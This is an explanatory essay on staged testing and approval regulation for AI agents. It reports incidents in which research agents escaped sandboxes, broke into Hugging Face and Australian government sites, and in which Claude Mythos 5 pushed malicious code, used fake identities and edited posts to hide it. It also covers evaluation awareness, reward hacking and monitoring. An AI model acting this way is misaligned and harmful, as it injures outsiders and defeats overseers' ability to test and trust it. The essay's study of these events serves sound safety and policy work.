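The test encouraged the agents to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A persistent agent with no honest way to finish will keep trying other ways, so testers should remove impossible tasks, or include them deliberately and watch what the agents do.

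Cleanup also mattered, because on July 19 agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Crop developers search old plots for volunteer plants for much the same reason.

OpenAI has since blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and cut their access to outside networks. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. It plans to monitor agents' written reasoning and to build several independent barriers, so that a single flaw no longer lets an agent escape.

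### Australia and the United Nations

OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had also accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and testing. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that agents broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach itself. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said officials learned of it almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it.

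There is less evidence about the United Nations case. Hale (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI agents scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times in three months, or about 180 times a day. Scanning a system means looking for ways in, and doesn't imply that the agents got in.

### The fake contributors

AISI's test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. The simulated network was the intended target, but nothing prevented the agents from acting outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent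 to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

Across 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a real open-source project and submitted malicious code to it. It then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

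One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The ten runs are therefore not independent failures, so the share of runs that went wrong is a poor estimate of how often an agent would reach outside systems when acting alone.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team found out on the morning of July 28, when a general monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised actions had begun on July 25. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm. It concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful, since no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

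AISI reported the incident to GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. It published its account on August 4. It now requires testers to justify internet access and is building monitors that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

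### The replays

In its reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

When the record of an agent's work outgrows its memory, the agent continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Software simulated the replies from the outside world, so nothing reached a real person.

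Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after the researchers added all 16 pieces of new information. But when they asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Testers would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

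A gate that relied on interviewing Mythos 5 would therefore have been misleading, because the model could identify the harm when asked and still cause it while working on a task. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that attacking would hurt someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let the task continue. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding tool and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to monitor, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the same invalid arguments.

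They tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was more widespread, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
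| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not very reassuring, because a more capable model might have got past the obstacles that stopped it. The low rates for Anthropic's newest models are hard to interpret because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their behaviour was being tested.

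Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately examined the original runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. AISI's figures can't show which explanation is right, because both training and test recognition changed between versions.

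### Why staging has to begin before release

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems in four earlier incidents, during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

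OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's partner left one out by mistake, and AISI left one out on purpose. In all three cases, the agents reached outsiders during the equivalent of a drug's preclinical stage. A drug at that stage can harm the laboratory's animals, but it can't seek out people elsewhere, as an agent can if its test site has any connection to the outside world.

Both July tests had zero exposure if measured by number of users, but OpenAI's agents ran in many copies, some for a long time, and gained permissions that nobody had given them. Testers also remove safeguards at this stage, so a model may be most dangerous before any customer has used it. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym.

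A testing scheme that starts at release would therefore start too late. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it had planned a launch, but it never planned to launch the research model that broke into Hugging Face, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered it. AISI's case supports this argument less clearly, because Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to invited organisations. But a decision to release a model to trusted defenders would still not have covered what it might do in a test with open internet access and an impossible task.

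Staging would have to start when an agent first gets tools that could affect anything outside its sandbox, which often happens in training. In OpenAI's account, the first attempt to get out of the sandbox came from an agent in a training run, whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not reach. A developer could limit the number of copies, running time and network connections in each training run and test, and require evidence before loosening any limit. Automatic rules would have to trigger most stops, because no committee could read hundreds of millions of transcripts.

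These limits would slow research, and a developer could reasonably object that most training runs are harmless. The limits could be light for an agent on a machine with no network connection. Strict limits are most justified when the agent can hack, safeguards are missing, and there is any route to outside systems, including through a shared service such as Artifactory.

### Is this what tests are for?

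AISI argues in its *Incident Report* that this is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" before more capable models are in wide use. A study that finds a drug toxic in rats has succeeded, and by the same logic, so has a test that provokes an agent into misbehaving. If AISI had left every safeguard on, it might have learned much less about Mythos 5. As far as is known, the incident did little damage, and it led to better monitoring and a new set of tests for later models.

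The argument holds only if testers catch the behaviour before it harms outsiders and the findings change what the testers do next. AISI came fairly close to meeting the first condition, although its agents had three days and a maintainer had to reject the code. OpenAI did not, because Hugging Face had to discover and stop the attack itself. On the second condition, OpenAI's staff had valuable results by the end of June. They had seen agents leave notes for one another, reach the internet and use a shared service to move through the network, but the test continued.

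The test would also have to require a real connection. AISI's replays suggest that its original test didn't require one, since Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack in 60% of simulated runs without endangering anyone. However, the researchers already knew what to look for because the real incident had happened first. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

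The best argument for some real-world testing is that simulations may stop working. In 89% of its simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's output stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. If future models can detect every simulation, testers will learn less from simulated tests, but connecting the models to real systems would again endanger people who never agreed to take part.

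## Legal gates: EU real-world testing rules and drug-style approval

OpenAI did not need permission to run the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A European Union law governs real-world testing of AI but covers few agents. In the United States, politicians, researchers and AI companies have argued since at least 2023 about going further and giving a regulator the power to block a model's release, as the FDA can block a drug's. The White House considered the idea in May 2026.

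### What the EU law covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk if it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit and policing. It can also count as high-risk if it keeps a product safe and that product is covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices, toys and cars.

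Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for testing these systems on real people before they go on sale. The Act defines such a test as a temporary one that takes place outside a laboratory or simulation and gathers data to check that the system meets the Act's requirements (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act from July 27. Article 60 used to cover only the uses in Annex III, but now also covers the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets each member country write rules for testing the products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery.

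The amendments delayed the main high-risk duties but not the testing rules, which took effect on August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The other dates come from *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing (Articles 60 and 61) | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
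| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for the products in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A company can therefore run an official test of whether its hiring software meets requirements that will not bind it until December 2027. Until then it can also sell the software without meeting them, so it has less reason to run the test. The European Union says it delayed the requirements partly because technical standards and the national authorities that enforce the Act arrived late. Testing also depends on national authorities, which have to approve the tests.

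### The conditions for a test

The company first writes a plan describing the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless the country's law does not allow approval by silence, as activeMind.legal's *Article 60* sets out. The FDA's 30-day limit for first human trials works similarly. But the FDA has had decades to hire and train reviewers, while a new authority with too few staff would approve tests by missing the deadline.

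The company must also register the test in an EU database. By default only officials can see the entry, so a hotel that received strange emails from a test could not look it up. The test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more without a new approval, but it must notify the authority and explain why.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the company has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. It also has to tell them that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test does not harm the people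 involved.

Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The company must report any serious incident and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test and recall the system. Authorities can inspect without warning, and the company is liable for any damage.

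These rules give an outside body a say before a test begins, but they do not create stages. Article 60 requires no smaller test beforehand and does not limit the number of participants, whereas the EU's directive on modified organisms lets a developer enlarge a release only if earlier results indicate that the next step is safe. The company must tell the authority how the test turned out, but no particular result bars the system from sale. Whether it can be sold depends on a separate assessment, which the company carries out itself for most Annex III systems.

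### Why most agents fall outside the law

Whether the Act covers an agent depends on its intended purpose, as described in the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The booking agent isn't high-risk, because travel is not one of the eight areas. If the firm sold the same agent to rank job applicants, it would be high-risk. An agent advertised for any office task is harder to classify, because the Act has no high-risk category for general-purpose agents. The term "Agentic AI" appears in the 2026 amendments only in a list of codes for the kinds of technology an assessment body is qualified to examine. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval before a release.

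Article 60 would probably not have applied to the July incidents even if the Act classed hacking agents as high-risk. The article covers only tests that a company plans to run outside a sandbox, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside one.

The consent rule has a similar gap because it protects only people who take part in a test. The ten volunteers with the booking agent would sign a form, but the rule wouldn't require consent from the hotel clerk who answers the agent's email or from a programmer whose project an agent attacked.

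The rule on reversing decisions suits software that gives advice better than software that acts, because a person such as a recruiter can ignore advice. On a strict reading, the booking agent could hold refundable seats and draft emails but never send one, since nobody can unsend an email. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's safeguards for cars and aircraft but omits this rule, perhaps because nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. If the EU extends these rules to general-purpose agents, it will need something between keeping the rule and dropping it, such as requiring a person's approval for any action that can't be undone.

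### Tests tied to a veto

Article 60 governs how a company tests, whereas approval regulation also lets a regulator decide whether the company may take a further step, such as releasing a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a firm must run tests before that step and the regulator uses the results to decide.

They argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that needs the results can insist on good methods, and a firm that faces a demanding regulator runs more tests than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has to keep the regulator's trust for its next application. Most of the cost to a firm comes from the trials, not the final decision.

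Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make this work for drugs and ask whether they hold for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models).

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule, which stays the same | Others can retrain a model or add tools, and it is unclear when the result is a new product |
| Identifiable firms | Each drug has a sponsor with staff who deal with the regulator | There are a few well-known developers, but many firms adapt their models and know less about them |
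| Known harms | Doctors know to check the liver and can count the cases | Nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate how likely they are |
| Observable testing | Registries, hospitals and outside statisticians are involved | Tests happen inside the company, which may not document them |
| Enforceability | Insurers won't normally pay for an unapproved drug | A laboratory might train a model in secret or abroad, or someone might steal one |

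Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of known harms perhaps the most important problem. For some risks, people can list the possible outcomes but not their odds, whereas for AI the list itself is incomplete, and testers mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Regulators made the same mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even when regulators know what to look for, they need a lot of staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

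Enforcement looks easier than it did in 2024, at least for models that run on a company's own servers, because an order from the US government was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it. Tests look no easier to observe, since OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would not have known any sooner.

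A veto over release would not prevent harm during development, such as that break-in. Someone could also steal an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually poses no further danger. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs and some later modifications.

### Learning from mistakes

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work. Lighter rules for AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, might similarly help regulators learn what they need to measure.

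Carpenter and Ezell warn that this approach is limited because the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. Congress passed the drug law of 1938 after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It could learn from those deaths because the country and its government were still intact. For catastrophic risks, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that strict rules may have to come before the harm.

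Regulators therefore need the strictest rules where they have the least data. Carpenter and Ezell also caution that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule available. Regulators can get some evidence without waiting for a disaster by measuring what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. But the AI Security Institute's replays showed how much a model's behaviour depends on its situation, so ability tests can show which models need strict rules, but not that a model is safe.

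### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary scheme

President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the White House was studying a possible order on AI models that create security weaknesses. Under such an order, companies would release these models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, May 6, 2026).

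The draft that followed was much milder. Developers could volunteer to let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, though some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed the order after inviting AI executives to the signing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had urged him to reconsider.

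On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Daily and colleagues report that Senator Josh Hawley wanted a compulsory version and that Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

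Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So in June the United States had a testing scheme that gave it no power to block a model, and the block it did impose was not part of a testing scheme. Basing such blocks on test results would have helped Anthropic as well as the public, because the company could have known before the launch which results would get its model blocked.

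AI companies disagree about whether a regulator should be able to veto a release. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers and can ground it later. OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. The evaluator's findings could still embarrass a company or give its customers a reason to wait, but by Carpenter and Ezell's reasoning, a company has less reason to run a test that might go badly if its release can't be blocked.

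Aviation is a good model in one respect, because its regulators have long experience with products that change, though they also make mistakes with such products. American officials approved Boeing's 737 MAX as an update of an older aircraft without fully understanding its new flight-control software, and grounded it only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

Support for a veto grew in the autumn. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that satisfying the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that kind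 of requirement (iFeng, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). He does not want AI development to stop, but he wants developers to have to prove that their products are safe (Huxiu, 2026, *Hinton最新访谈*).

By December 4, Congress had three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would test advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None of the three is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. They think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

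### What the FDA's veto has achieved

Supporters of approval often cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but only a handful in the United States. At the time, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more data. She didn't know about the birth defects when she began, and doctors in West Germany and Australia discovered them while she waited.

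Her delay helped because patients in other countries were already taking the drug. AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so if every regulator made them wait, nobody would learn much from the delay. A delay is more useful if a small group uses the model during it, which is a reason to combine a veto with stages.

The FDA's veto has also removed many ineffective drugs. After 1962 the agency reviewed drugs it had approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective. But this success is only loosely relevant to AI, because current proposals are mainly about safety. The FDA's record on safety is weaker, as its approval of rofecoxib showed. A trial of 3,000 patients can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure but may miss rare harms, and supporters of an FDA for AI mostly want it to prevent rare disasters.

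The FDA also has less influence over a company once its drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition that its developer study real use would probably have the same problem, unless the approval expired on a fixed date.

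### The cost of delay

The best argument against requiring approval is that delay also kills people. If a good drug arrives a year late, the patients it would have saved that year look like any other victims of their disease. The public blames a regulator for a harmful drug but rarely for a late one, so the regulator has a reason to be too cautious. AI that speeds up medical research or finds cancers earlier could save many lives, and if it also makes the economy grow faster, delaying it leaves people poorer than they would have been.

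The record of drug regulation supports this argument. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years of life lost. The FDA could still reject drugs throughout this period, so the finding supports faster reviews more than it supports ending reviews.

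In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed this. If the analysis is right, a 30-day limit on reviewing an AI model could push officials to approve doubtful models just before the deadline.

In principle, one can weigh the two costs. Let *b* be the number of lives that a new model would save each month compared with the model already in use, and *t* the length of the review in months. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the number of people it would then kill, and *q* the chance that the review catches it. The review saves more lives than it costs if

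*q* × *p* × *H* > *b* × *t*.

Suppose the model would save 1,000 lives a month, the review takes three months and catches half of all dangerous models, and a dangerous model would kill a million people (*H*). Delaying the model for review would then lead to 3,000 deaths that it could have prevented. On average, the review saves more lives than that if *p*, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above 3,000/500,000, or 0.6%, which is about one model in 170. With a one-month review, the break-even point falls to one in 500. Much of the disagreement about approval is about *p* and *H*, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate them.

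In this formula, AI differs from many drugs because users can keep using the previous model during a review, so *b* counts only the improvement. A patient whose only effective drug is under review may have nothing else to take. If developers can build the next model while the regulator examines this one, a three-month review keeps the public about three months behind, and that delay does not grow with each release. It is still a substantial loss when models improve quickly.

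### Who can afford the tests

Approval also tends to favour big companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over many products. OpenAI or Google could afford Hinton's billion dollars, but it would put most start-ups out of business. After the 1962 law, the number of new drugs a year fell from about 40 to about 16, according to a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, although the decline had begun before the law passed. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the FDA's rules had hurt research at small companies far more than at large ones, which gained from the weaker competition.

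Small drug companies survived largely by specialising. They discover many new drugs, then often sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the late trials. AI start-ups could similarly build products on approved models, though they would then depend on the companies they might otherwise have replaced.

The simplest remedy is to require approval only for the most capable models, since few start-ups can afford to train one. But the cost of matching an existing model keeps falling, so small companies will eventually train models above any fixed threshold of ability. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best when there are only a few firms to watch, which gives a regulator some reason to welcome the concentration that critics fear.

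Opponents also warn that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because Europe long had looser standards than the United States and then moved towards the American ones. But one country with lax rules matters more for AI than for drugs, because a bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, while an agent can attack computers anywhere.

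### Models that last a few weeks

The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months, after trials that take years. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer would replace a model several times before a regulator on the FDA's schedule finished studying it, and the regulator's findings would describe a product that few people used.

The FDA can move much faster when the evidence is ready. In 2020 it authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after they applied. The companies had started their main trial of about 44,000 people only that July. Infections were common that autumn, so the trial quickly had enough cases to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A test for a rare catastrophe would not gather cases that quickly, and a larger staff could not speed it up.

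Frequent releases may also give the regulator more influence. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies behave well partly because they will need approval for their next product. An AI developer that needs approval every month or two would have even more reason not to hide a bad result.

Drug regulators also have a way to handle products that change every year. Flu vaccine makers switch to new strains each season, and the FDA does not make them repeat their large trials, because the manufacturing process stays the same and there are decades of experience with similar changes. AI developers could ask for the same treatment, much as medical device makers do when they agree on updates in advance. But a description of how an AI model will be retrained is not yet enough to predict how its behaviour will change, and an update can bring new faults along with new abilities, as GPT-6.1 Astra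 did.

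## What carries over when the tested system adapts, recognises tests or spreads

The FDA applies lighter requirements to flu vaccines updated for new strains because it assumes that small changes to a vaccine have predictable effects. Staged trials depend on several assumptions like this one. Most are so safe in a drug trial that nobody mentions them, but five matter for AI agents.

| Assumption | Drugs | Modified crops | Gene drives | AI agents |
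|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested thing stays the same | Yes | Nearly | Resistant copies build up | Memory and tools change |
| It does not respond to being tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often false |
| Units do not affect one another | Usually, except for vaccines | No, because pollen travels | No, because drives spread | No, if agents see one another's work |
| Good results predict the next stage | Often enough to be useful | Less often, because small plots miss distant pollen | For the first few generations | Disputed |
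| The people at risk have agreed | Yes | Their government has | Communities near the site have | Users have, but strangers haven't |

### Memory and new tools

A developer can freeze a model's version, much as a drug company fixes a pill's recipe. But after a month of work, the booking agent has built up notes on travellers, airlines and the shortcuts that worked. Retesting only after updates wouldn't catch this change.

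*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much an agent's history can matter. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

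In one experiment, agents running on the same model worked on two problems. During the first, some could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, while others saw an empty record. Both groups saw an empty record during the second. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, which could be due to chance. So testers can control some of this drift by limiting what an agent carries from one job to the next. But travellers want an agent that remembers they hate early flights, and a trial of an agent that forgets everything each evening shows little about an agent that keeps its memory. If the firm wants its agent to keep its memory, it has to test the agent that way. It could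 run a few copies a month ahead of the rest, so that faults caused by long histories appear in those copies first.

New tools are harder to plan for. Some patients in a drug trial start taking other medicines, but random assignment spreads those patients across both groups. By contrast, if a large airline adds its own AI assistant to its website, every copy of the booking agent may encounter it within a week. A coding agent can also write tools for itself. The firm can allow only tools on a fixed list, but the agent will then get stuck more often.

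### Recognising a test

A pill works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but people often behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models may do the same. A model might behave well in a test, or hide an ability, because the result could decide whether its developer releases or retrains it.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises it. The earlier Mythos 5 had raised the possibility in only 2% of the simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran after the July incident. But when they asked it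 afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model's written reasoning may have left out something it had already worked out.

A cautious agent might consider that any task could be a test, including real work, without concluding that it is one. Its suspicion would then not separate tests from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with live use by how often a model called Beam says it is being tested. The rates were similar, except in tests where a user tries to talk the model out of its rules. Drug researchers make a comparable check when they ask patients to guess which treatment they got. The report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

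A more direct approach is to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which peralice calls very tentative. It used a honeypot, a test that offers an agent a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

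Anthropic has also examined its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, these readings linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

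Test recognition could greatly weaken a safety record. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of its runs and behaves well in those runs only because of that suspicion. Of 1,000 clean runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the 3/*n* rule, 40 clean runs rule out only misconduct rates above about 7%. This case is pessimistic, but testers can't rule it out by adding more runs of the same kind. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test recognition in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

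Testers can't simply adjust the measured rate upwards, either. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, an agent that believes its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, which makes the rate too high. An agent that believes someone is judging it may hold back, which makes the rate too low, and an agent can believe both. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

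### Why blinding doesn't solve it

Drug researchers deal with expectations by blinding, which means not telling patients whether they are getting the drug or the placebo. In a double-blind trial, the doctors don't know either. Everyone still knows there is a trial, which may change how patients behave, but this affects both groups, so it mostly cancels out when researchers compare them.

In a trial of an AI agent, the agent is the treatment, and it is also what reacts to being tested. A firm can blind the graders. Vaid, for example, used AI graders that weren't told what each agent had seen. But the agent has to read its instructions, the web pages and the error messages, and any of these can reveal the test. The firm also can't cancel out the effect of being tested by comparing the agent with a second group, because it wants to know what the agent does when nobody is testing it.

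One partial substitute is to observe the agent doing real jobs, which contain no artificial details for it to recognise. But real jobs rarely offer the temptations that testers most want to study, and testers can't safely connect an agent to real systems just to see whether it attacks them. Another is to interfere with the model's internal signals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed signals associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most firms that buy an agent don't have.

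An easier option is for the firm to tell the booking agent before every job, real or staged, that the job may be a test. The notice then gives the agent no clue about which jobs are tests, and if the possibility of an audit makes it behave well, it does so on real jobs too. But it would be dangerous for the agent to always suspect that the world is simulated, because it might treat a real hotel clerk as a character. The notice should therefore include a warning that the people may be real, even if everything else is staged.

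Ideally, a model would behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Testers could measure this by adding and removing clues that the model is being tested, as peralice did, and could require the difference in behaviour to be small before the model passes a gate. A small difference would be only moderate evidence of invariance, since a model that had already recognised the test would have no reason to react to one more clue.

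### When one agent's conduct changes another's

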